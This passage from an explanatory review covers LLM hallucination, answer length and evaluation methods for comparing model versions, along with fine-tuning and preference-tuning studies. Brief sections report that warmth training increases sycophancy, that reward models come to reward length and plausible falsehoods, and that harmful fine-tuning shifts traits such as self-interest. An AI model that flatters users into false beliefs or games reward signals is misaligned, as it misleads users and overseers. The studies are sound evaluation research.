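In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) repeated the position test on 11 open models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families, with reasoning switched off. On a broad set of factual prompts, all 11 models made claims that were less likely to be supported towards the end of the response. For Qwen3-32B, the estimated share of unsupported claims was 11% at the start and rose by about 150% by the end. Claude labelled the claims using web search, and nobody checked a sample of its labels by hand.

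Image captions show a similar pattern. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) studied captions by LLaVA-1.5, an older model that describes pictures. It found that 4.1% of the objects mentioned in the first claim were not in the picture, compared with 17.9% from the fourth claim onwards. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) ran experiments that changed the image or the accompanying text, and proposes that context may cause such errors, rather than length itself.

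*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), by contrast, found no systematic rise in hallucination towards the end of answers. It averaged results by each claim's position in the answer, so only longer answers contributed to the later averages. If models write more about subjects they know well, this could hide a decline in accuracy within individual answers. Chakrabarti's regression reduces this problem by giving each response its own baseline.

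Chakrabarti seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues on propagation. The next table shows how often a claim was unsupported, depending on whether the previous claim was supported. It covers only responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims, which partly controls for the difficulty of the subject.

| Model | After a supported claim | After an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference in points |
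|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 |

Chakrabarti uses the ratio and concludes that errors snowball faster in larger models. But the difference between the two rates is almost the same for models with 1.7 billion or more parameters. The ratio keeps rising because the larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim.

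Chakrabarti's 21-point difference corresponds to an autocorrelation of roughly 0.2, compared with 0.1 for Zhao and colleagues. Part of this gap may arise because Zhao and colleagues subtract each biography's own error rate, while Chakrabarti pools responses, so a few very difficult subjects can make errors seem more likely to lead to further errors than they are. The two associations are fairly similar, although one paper describes "weak" propagation and the other describes snowballing.

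Chakrabarti also intervened after the first unsupported claim. When a model's next-token probabilities diverged sharply from a larger model's, a program lowered the probability of tokens with an unusual gap between the two models. At the best setting for each model, this cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. But the first error stayed in the text, and the larger model may have contributed knowledge that the smaller one lacked. The experiment therefore shows that outside help can prevent later errors, but not that the first error caused them.

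The task probably explains more of the disagreement than the choice of model. In a biography, one fact seldom depends on another, so a model can get a birthday wrong and a university right. In Zhang and colleagues' questions, the model answers first and then has to justify that answer. Errors can also carry forward in research agents, which search and write over many steps and build on their earlier findings. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced chains of dependent errors in such agents. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the run.

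An evaluator can test for propagation directly by repairing the first error. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) describes a suitable design. It collected 600 responses to SimpleQA questions from three models and found 128 in which at least one later claim built on a wrong fact. After removing unclear cases, it prepared two replacements for the wrong fact in each response, the correct answer and a different wrong answer. The model then continues from each altered version. If errors propagate, the continuation should contain fewer errors after the correct answer than after the new wrong one. The wrong replacement is needed for comparison because every response in the test already had a later error, so some would improve on a second attempt regardless of which fact they started from.

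## Comparing two versions of a model

When a developer replaces version A of a model with version B, users may complain that B rambles and gets more facts wrong. To check this, an evaluator needs answers from both versions to the same prompts under otherwise identical conditions. A further experiment is needed to find which training change is responsible, because A and B may differ in dozens of ways.

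### Setting up the comparison

1. Choose prompts like those users send, and note for each one the shortest sufficient answer or the points a good answer must contain.
2. Keep the same system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), token limit, reasoning setting and temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is.
3. Use one judge, one judge prompt and one claim splitter for both versions, and check both against the same saved evidence.
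4. Collect several answers per prompt from each version at its natural length.
5. Ask both versions for the same length and collect a second set.
6. Subtract A's result from B's on every prompt, separately for length, number of claims, precision, recall and abstentions.

The evaluator should also compare A with itself, which Jerry Kaplan calls a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The difference should be close to zero, but two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for such comparisons. The evaluator can also test the checker by falsifying one claim in 20 in a copy of A's answers. Measured precision should then fall by about five points. A checker that shows a fall of only one point would miss most real drift.

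Setting the temperature to zero makes answers more repeatable, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against doing this just to reduce noise. Doing so changes the behaviour under test and can make scores vary more between questions. On a one-word true-or-false test, for example, the model would always get a question right if it used to do so 60% of the time, and never if it used to do so 40% of the time. Averaging several answers to each question at the normal temperature avoids this problem.

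### Splitting the added errors

The number of false claims in an answer is:

errors = claims × (1 − precision)

Suppose A makes 20 claims per answer at 95% precision and B makes 40 at 90%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A then makes one false claim per answer and B makes four. If n is the number of claims and e is the error rate, or 1 − precision, the three added errors divide as follows:

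from extra claims = (n_B − n_A) × (e_A + e_B) / 2 = 20 × 7.5% = 1.5

from lower precision = (e_B − e_A) × (n_A + n_B) / 2 = 5% × 30 = 1.5

The midpoints are a convention. The 20 extra claims would add one error at A's error rate and two at B's, so the formula uses the rate halfway between.

With real data, the evaluator should do this for each prompt and then average the results. Multiplying the average number of claims by the average error rate can give the wrong number of errors. For example, if one answer has ten claims, all true, and another has 30 claims, six of them false, the averages are 20 claims and 90% precision. Multiplying 20 claims by the 10% error rate gives two errors per answer, but the real average is three. The evaluator should separately count prompts on which either version abstained, because precision is undefined for an answer with no claims.

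Some of the precision loss may itself be due to length, since Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o became less precise when they asked it for more words. The matched-length run can separate the two effects:

| Version | Length requested | Claims | Precision | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short | 20 | 95% | 1.0 |
| B | Short | 20 | 93% | 1.4 |
| A | Long | 40 | 92% | 3.2 |
| B | Long | 40 | 90% | 4.0 |

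At either length, B is two points less precise than A, so the other three points of the five-point fall come from length. Dividing the 1.5 errors from lower precision in the same proportion gives 0.9 for length and 0.6 for the version. Length also accounts for the 1.5 errors from extra claims, which brings its share to 2.4 of the three added errors. Most of the added errors would therefore disappear if B wrote shorter answers. If the gap were one point in short answers and five in long ones, B's precision would fall faster with length than A's, and the evaluator should report both gaps.

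Models often miss a requested length, so the comparison should use the lengths they produced. Asking for a length can also affect accuracy. Comparing A's natural answers with those it wrote when asked for about the same length estimates that effect. A length-controlled win rate can't replace this run, because it adjusts a judge's preferences and doesn't measure precision.

### How certain the difference is

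Claims from one answer are not independent. A model with little information about an obscure actor may get his birthplace, school and first film all wrong. For 200 answers with 30 claims each and 90% precision, treating the 6,000 claims as independent gives a 95% interval of ±0.8 points. If any two claims in the same answer have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9 times as large, and the interval widens to ±1.5 points.

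The size of this correction varies. On three tests with groups of related questions, Miller found that standard errors were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large after allowing for the grouping. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), resampling distinct prompts instead of single responses made the intervals a median of 2.27 times as wide. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a similar change made the intervals only 1.11 to 1.27 times as wide.

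A bootstrap like YapBench's makes this correction automatically if the program draws whole prompts, each with every claim from both versions' answers. In each round it recalculates the difference in precision:

D = Σ wᵢ s_Bᵢ / Σ wᵢ n_Bᵢ − Σ wᵢ s_Aᵢ / Σ wᵢ n_Aᵢ

Here wᵢ is the number of times the program drew prompt i, n is the number of claims in a version's answer to that prompt, and s is the number of those claims that are supported. *MisleadQA* (2026) also uses the same draws for every model, which keeps the comparison paired. If several prompts paraphrase one question or concern the same person, the program should draw them as a group.

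Miller considers a bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, because the standard error of the prompt-by-prompt differences is enough. The formula above is a difference between two ratios, so a bootstrap is more convenient. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) also uses one because some of its measures are correlations.

Comparing two versions prompt by prompt and averaging several answers to each prompt can let a test detect much smaller differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two typical models must reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant with neither method, 8 points with one of them, and 2 to 4 points with both. Wang used only tests with right and wrong answers, so the gain may differ for long texts.

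To decide how many prompts to use, the evaluator can run a small pilot and apply Miller's formula. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, it reduces to:

prompts needed = 7.85 × (variance of the prompt-by-prompt differences) / δ²

If those differences have a standard deviation of 12 points, detecting a three-point fall takes about 126 prompts. In an example, Miller uses a variance of 1/9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates that 969 questions are needed. However, Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models, which gives a variance of 1/12 and would require about 727 questions.

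Two versions can differ in accuracy even when a test finds no significant difference. Kaplan's earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), sets in advance the smallest difference that matters and accepts two systems as equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference between them lies inside that margin. With a margin of two points, an interval from −1.6 to +0.6 would pass, while one from −4 to +3 would be inconclusive.

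Adding prompts doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance in a safety benchmark's average score to differences between three judges. Using the same judge for both versions helps because, as Kaplan argues, biases that affect both equally cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. But a length bias doesn't cancel out when B's answers are longer, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison with a second judge.

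### Isolating one training change

Released models usually differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which change caused a fault. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* compares two reasoning models, o1 and the later o3, on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. o3 answered 59% correctly and o1 answered 47%, but o3 also had a higher hallucination rate, 33% compared with 16%. OpenAI says that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and that it needs more research to explain the results.

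If both rates are shares of all the questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 left 8%. The midpoint calculation then attributes about nine of o3's 17 extra errors per 100 questions to answering more often, and about eight to a higher error rate among its answers. The questions that only o3 attempted were probably harder than average, so its higher error rate doesn't show that it knew less than o1. The figures also don't show which part of o3's training made it more willing to answer.

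A developer can answer that kind of question with an ablation, which changes one ingredient and keeps the rest of the training the same. Suppose they suspect that long example answers in supervised fine-tuning made B verbose. They return to the checkpoint before that stage and train two copies on the same prompts in the same order, one with long example answers and the other with short ones. The original checkpoint is a poor control because further training of any kind can change a model. Long examples also contain more tokens, so a third copy should train on the short ones until it has seen as many tokens as the first.

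Varying the amount of the suspected training data gives stronger evidence than a single comparison. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B's answers hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off they shifted steadily as the share rose. The change was concentrated in a few traits, so a single overall score would have missed it. The study measured traits such as self-interest and compliance with harmful requests, so factual drift may behave differently. The findings are still a good reason to test each version with reasoning on and off, and to report results for each type of question.

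Randomness in training can also make two copies differ. Wang found that on one set of questions, models trained identically except for the seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run) differed significantly more often than chance would predict. The developer should therefore train each copy with several seeds and check that the difference recurs. They should also run the later stages of training on both copies, since a stage such as preference tuning could remove or enlarge the difference. People outside the company usually can't do any of this because they don't have the intermediate checkpoints.

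### Changes that can look like a worse model

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude had got worse in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that three changes to the product were the cause: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning, and a system prompt line that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task needed more.

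The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The limit had gone live with Opus 4.7 on 16 April, so anyone comparing Claude Code before and after that date might have blamed the new model. Testing both models with and without the limit would separate the effects of the two changes.

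**A changed judge.** If the judge changes between the test of A and the test of B, the evaluator should rescore both sets of answers with a single judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had the old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than the old one, and the new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

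For continuous monitoring, Li (2026) recommends in *Who Drifted* keeping a fixed set of answers that people have scored and regularly having the current judge rescore them. Because the answers never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. Li also found that running an ordinary significance test after every new result gave false alarms in 75% of cases where nothing had changed. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that even an unchanged judge can agree less with people when the answers change. Someone should therefore check a sample of claims from each version by hand.

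**Outdated answer keys.** Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined five factual benchmarks for questions whose answers change over time. By July 2025, 24% to 64% of those questions had outdated keys. One key still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. On 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong. These figures are approximate, because the automated search for current answers was only about 90% accurate. A model trained on newer data can therefore seem to have got worse, so the evaluator should look up the current answer to each question that A was marked right on and B was marked wrong on.

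**More abstention**

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%, so Astra could have answered at most 37% correctly, regardless of its knowledge. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only five percentage points on average across the models. Most of the variation in abstention therefore came from how readily each model answered.

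Abstention can also make a model look more accurate. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave acceptable descriptions of their subjects 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and abstained on about 31%, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.7% and abstained on about 3%. For long answers, the evaluator can compare precision on the prompts that both versions answered, then report separately what each version did on the others.

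## What supervised fine-tuning does to length and accuracy

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, including the token that ends each one, so if most examples end after one paragraph, it learns to stop there. It also learns how much detail to give and whether to use headings and lists. Training doesn't measure how much text each question needed, so the model also learns to copy any padding in the examples.

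The example answers used in fine-tuning can strongly affect how long a model's answers are, as two older open models suggest. On AlpacaEval, Alpaca-7B's answers averaged 396 characters and Vicuna-7B's averaged 1,044. Both models had 7 billion parameters, and neither had gone through preference tuning. Their example answers came from different sources, which probably explains much of the gap, although the models may have differed in other ways.

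### Training on the longest examples

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from the 52,000 used for Alpaca. They compared this model with models trained on all 52,000 examples, on the 1,000 that GPT-3.5 Turbo rated highest, and on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that other researchers had chosen or written by hand.

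GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the longest examples to the LIMA model in 46.3% of comparisons and preferred the LIMA model in 28.3%. The rest were ties. Both models wrote answers of similar length, so a length bias in GPT-4 is unlikely to explain this result. Such a bias could explain part of the win over the model trained on all 52,000 examples, which wrote shorter answers. People also preferred the model trained on the longest examples to the one trained on all 52,000, in 71.0% of 425 judgments. The researchers had told them to ignore length, but they may not have been able to.

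LIMA's example answers were more than twice as long as the 1,000 longest from Alpaca, yet the models fine-tuned on each set wrote about the same amount. A developer therefore can't predict a model's answer length from the average length of its training examples alone, and has to measure it.

The new model matched or beat the LIMA model on standard tests of reasoning and factual knowledge. Those tests don't check each claim in a long answer, so they don't show whether the extra text was accurate. The comparisons also don't show whether the questions needed longer answers.

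### Reasoning examples in a chat model

Long examples can also teach a chat model to put its working in the visible answer. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal et al., 2026), a report on small open models from the French company Mistral AI, describes adding varying proportions of examples with long chains of thought to the chat models' fine-tuning data. A larger share of these examples raised science and mathematics scores, but the models' answers also began to include excessive reflection, self-talk and backtracking. In one sample answer to a problem about number bases, the model twice writes "Wait" and then checks its work another way.

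The report gives no figures for how often this happened or how much longer the answers became. Some of the extra text may have raised the scores, just as GPT-4 identified primes more accurately when it wrote out its working. A developer who looked only at the science and mathematics scores would count the change as an improvement, so they should also measure answer length on ordinary chat questions.

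A model can also become verbose because it fails to learn when to stop. After plain fine-tuning, the smallest, 3-billion-parameter Ministral reasoning model repeated itself and sometimes wrote without end. The developers reduced this with logit distillation, which trains the model to match a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token. Plain fine-tuning gives the model only the one token that appears in the example.

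### Examples that state facts the model doesn't know

Suppose a fine-tuning example asks where an obscure painter was born and gives the correct town. If the base model already associates the painter with that town, the example trains it to use that association. If not, the model can fit the example only by memorising the town. It may also learn to produce a plausible town whenever someone asks such a question, so even a correct example can train a model to make up answers.

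Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family. They used questions with short answers, such as "Where is Paris located?", and first had to establish which answers the model knew. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen example questions and answers. For every prompt they collected one answer made of the most probable tokens and 16 with some randomness, which gave 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

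- **Highly known** (24% of the questions): the most probable answer was correct for all ten prompts.
- **Maybe known** (23%): it was correct for some of the prompts.
- **Weakly known** (17%): it was never correct, but at least one of the random answers was.
- **Unknown** (36%): none of the 170 answers was correct.

The researchers built training sets of equal size in which the share of facts unknown to the model ranged from none to all. They tested each model on separate questions, so it had to rely on what it had learned before fine-tuning. At every training length, accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose.

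The harm appeared mainly late in training. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on a separate development set peaked after five to ten epochs, or passes through the training data. By then it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped at this peak, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, when the model had learned all the training examples, models trained on sets with unknown facts were much less accurate than models trained on the same sets without them.

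The next table shows the results of training on examples from only one group, or from the natural mixture of all four. "Early" means the model when it scored highest on the development set, and "late" means the model after 50 epochs.

| Training examples | All questions, early | All questions, late | Highly known questions, early | Highly known questions, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
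| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

The model trained only on unknown facts missed 44% of the questions that the base model had answered most reliably. Training only on highly known facts was safe but did not give the best result. Training on facts that the model recalled some of the time taught it to recall similar facts more reliably.

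Gekhman and colleagues also estimated the effect of learning each kind of example, using measurements from every epoch:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half the facts in a set are unknown, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. Accuracy with that mixture did fall by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at its early peak to 38.8% at the end of training. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the fine-tuning data, though the estimated effect was smaller. For example, learning unknown locations could make the model worse at naming founders.

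Early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that does best on the development set, avoids most of this damage. It may work less well when a model is learning many tasks whose performance peaks at different times. The researchers also tried replacing the training answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". With the half-unknown mixture and early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to 36%, because the model had learned to abstain on some questions it could have answered.

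### What a model does with an unfamiliar question

The "I don't know" result fits a more general pattern. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model answers an unfamiliar question with the kind of answer its fine-tuning data paired with unfamiliar questions.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one training set, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. This model answered familiar test questions sensibly. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions approached an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was. When the training answers were spread evenly over all four letters, the model's predictions moved towards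 an even split among all four instead.

When the researchers labeled unfamiliar general-knowledge training questions "I don't know", the model abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the label just as often but regardless of familiarity, the model abstained at about the same rate on easy and hard questions. Adding refusals to the training data is therefore not enough to teach a model when to abstain.

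The same pattern could affect the length of long-form answers. If the examples give full details about people the model has barely encountered, it may learn to write detailed biographies of people it knows little about. Shorter examples for unfamiliar people could teach it to write less about them. The multiple-choice results don't test this directly, because every answer is a single letter.

### A replication that disputes the cause

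*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the harm from training on unknown facts in newer open models (Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, and Llama 3.1 8B). The researchers trained on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested each model on other facts it had known well. In the smallest model, accuracy on those facts peaked at 93% within two epochs and fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy finished at 96%.

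Gekhman and colleagues took the spread of errors to other types of question as a sign that the model had learned a habit of answering without knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues argue instead that new facts mostly damage stored facts about similar names. To test this, they taught the model invented places and the countries they were in. Some names resembled real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others were codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The two kinds of fact were equally new, and the model learned both completely.

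With a million new facts, city-like names lowered accuracy on known places by 39 percentage points, while codes lowered it by no more than 4. The researchers also mixed pieces of the codes into the city-like names to vary how closely they resembled real ones. With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the two mixtures, and 10.3 for fully city-like names. The drop was larger when the base model's internal representations of the new names were more similar to those of real cities.

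This is strong evidence that a model can learn many unknown facts without losing old ones if the new names are distinctive. It doesn't fully rule out a learned habit of guessing, because codes are easy to tell apart from cities, and a model could learn to guess about codes while still using its knowledge for real places. The two explanations also concern partly different errors. Interference explains why a model loses facts it knew, while Kang and colleagues' results explain what it says about things it never knew.

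Accuracy fell less with ordinary training data. When the researchers fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, its accuracy on held-out known facts fell from 82.0% before training to 79.5% after. When they added a penalty for moving too far from an earlier checkpoint's next-token probabilities, which they call self-distillation, accuracy ended at 85.2% and answer quality did not fall. In the half-unknown experiment, the same method reduced the accuracy drop from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

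A developer can look for this fault in another model by collecting questions that the base model answers reliably, excluding them from the fine-tuning data, and testing every checkpoint on them. If accuracy rises and then falls, later training is probably damaging existing knowledge. Repeating the run without the unknown facts would show whether they caused the fall.

### FLAME: when better answers make a less accurate model

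The experiments on unknown facts used very short answers. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, studied biographies.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on two sets of biographies of 500 people. The model wrote one set on its own and the other with access to retrieved documents, which raised the biographies' factual precision from 39.1% to 55.4%. Yet when tested on new people, the model fine-tuned on the retrieval-assisted biographies scored 35.7%, while the one fine-tuned on its own biographies scored 37.9%. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score to facts in the retrieved text that the model didn't know.

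That gap of 2.2 points is small for a test on 183 people, but preference tuning widened it greatly. When DPO trained the model to prefer retrieved biographies to its own, precision fell to 23.5% and the average number of wrong claims per biography rose from 23.7 to 34.9. When the model wrote both biographies in each pair and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred, precision rose to 41.6%. Training a model to prefer accurate answers can therefore make it less accurate if those answers depend on knowledge it lacks.

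Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on general instructions. They trained the standard version on 3,200 instructions with answers written by people. For the FLAME version, they used a model to identify which instructions called for factual answers, and replaced the human answers to those with ones the base model had written after seeing five similar examples. They kept the human answers for all other instructions, such as requests for stories.

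Both versions then went through preference tuning. In the standard method, the model scored several of its own answers on how well they followed the instruction, and DPO then trained it to favour the best ones. FLAME added pairs of answers chosen for factual precision. The table gives the results for biographies.

| Version of Llama 2 70B | Factual precision | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
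| Base model, shown five example biographies | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Fine-tuned on human answers | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| FLAME fine-tuning | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Human answers, then standard preference tuning | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| FLAME fine-tuning and preference tuning | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Fine-tuning on human answers roughly doubled the number of wrong claims, from 13.5 to 26.8, but the number of correct claims also rose. About 9.8 of the 13.3 added errors came from extra claims and 3.5 from a higher error rate, according to the midpoint calculation for comparing two versions. The greater length may also explain some of the rise in error rate, and the base model had an advantage because it was shown five biographies first.

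FLAME fine-tuning removed 7.3 wrong claims per biography, but also 1.2 correct ones. It did not make the model worse at following instructions, with a 51.2% win rate on AlpacaEval against the model trained on human answers. Using the base model's answers for every instruction gave a win rate of 48.1%, so the human answers were still useful for non-factual requests. Precision did not improve on a separate collection of 141 knowledge questions, where it was 54.4% with human answers and 54.2% with FLAME fine-tuning.

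Standard preference tuning made the model's answers about 22% longer on biographies and 64% longer on AlpacaEval. The tuned model won 72.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons with its predecessor but made 8.2 more false claims per biography. On AlpacaEval's factual questions, precision rose from 38.6% to 41.6%, but false claims also rose, from 29.0 to 34.6.

The complete FLAME method had higher precision and made fewer wrong claims than the standard method, with a win rate of 51.2% against it. Asked about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the standard model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a fairly short one. FLAME's precision was still lower than the base model's, and its biographies contained about twice as many wrong claims as the base model's.

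### Training for warmth

Fine-tuning a model only to change its tone can also lower its accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models (8 to 70 billion parameters) on the rewritten replies.

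The warm models made more errors on all four tests. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase on unmodified questions was 7.43 points, much lower than the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. The gap grew to 11 points when the researchers changed the questions so that the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

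The warm models' answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877 for the originals. After the researchers adjusted for length, warmth training still raised the error rate by 6.99 points, so length does not explain the errors. As in the 2023 comparison of GPT-4 versions, accuracy fell while answers got shorter.

Ibrahim and colleagues separated the effect of warmth from that of fine-tuning itself by training three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. A harmful effect of the data or of further training in general should have appeared in these models too. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, applied this control to only two models.

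The warm models scored about as well as the originals on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Using system prompts to request warmth, without fine-tuning, produced similar errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

The controls don't isolate the effect of friendliness. The warm style included validating language, so the examples may have taught the models to agree with users. That would help explain why the gap widened when users stated false beliefs, but the warm models also did worse on plain questions. The rewriting could also have introduced inaccuracies that the researchers missed, since they compared only 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies with the originals. A developer who wants a warmer model could check every rewritten reply for changed claims, then train one copy on warm replies that still correct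 the user and another on warm replies that mostly agree. If only the second copy became less accurate, the agreement in the examples would be the likely cause.

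## What preference tuning does to length and accuracy

In the comparisons used for preference tuning, raters choose the longer answer somewhat more often than the shorter one. Tuning can amplify this usually mild preference until the model's answers are twice as long as the ones raters preferred. Raters also miss many factual errors, so the same training can reward a false answer that sounds right.

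### Length in the comparisons

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted the words in preferred and rejected answers from four sets of comparisons.

| Comparisons | Who chose | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 words | 175 words | 13% |
| RLHFlow (a mixture of open datasets) | Mixed | 167 words | 140 words | 19% |
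| Chatbot Arena | Users | 192 words | 160 words | 20% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 words | 239 words | 36% |

Part of each gap may reflect quality, because better answers can also be fuller. The rating method may also matter. GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback answers separately for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following, but gave only an overall preference for AlpacaEval. Zhang and colleagues think the separate scores made GPT-4's choices depend less on surface features. The two sets contain different answers, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

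Another way to measure the tendency is to count how often the longer answer wins. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, did this for three datasets that they then used to train models:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons in which people judged long answers to open-ended questions. The longer answer won 55.7% of the time.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. The longer one won 59.6% of the time.
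- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of machine-written replies in conversations. The labels come from the prompts that produced the replies, so a reply written under an instruction to be unhelpful counts as rejected. The longer reply won 63.1% of the time.

### How a reward model comes to reward length

Developers usually train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two answers' scores, r, into a probability:

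P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

If the model gives both answers the same score, the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Now suppose that every pair has one long and one short answer, and that the model can detect no other difference. It can add a bonus m to every long answer. If long answers win a share p of the comparisons, the average loss becomes:

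−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

The loss is lowest when the bonus m equals log(p / (1 − p)). For RLCD, where p is 0.631, the best bonus is 0.54, which lowers the loss to 0.658. The loss depends only on which answer won, so the bonus reduces it by the same amount whether raters cared about length or chose the longer answers for some other reason.

The size of the imbalance doesn't predict how strongly a reward model relies on length. On the WebGPT dataset, the best bonus lowers the loss only to 0.687, yet the reward model trained on that dataset had the strongest correlation between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues measured this correlation using eight sampled answers to each prompt. They then discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference, and trained new reward models on the remaining pairs.

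| Dataset | Accuracy, all data | Correlation with length, all data | Accuracy, balanced data | Correlation with length, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

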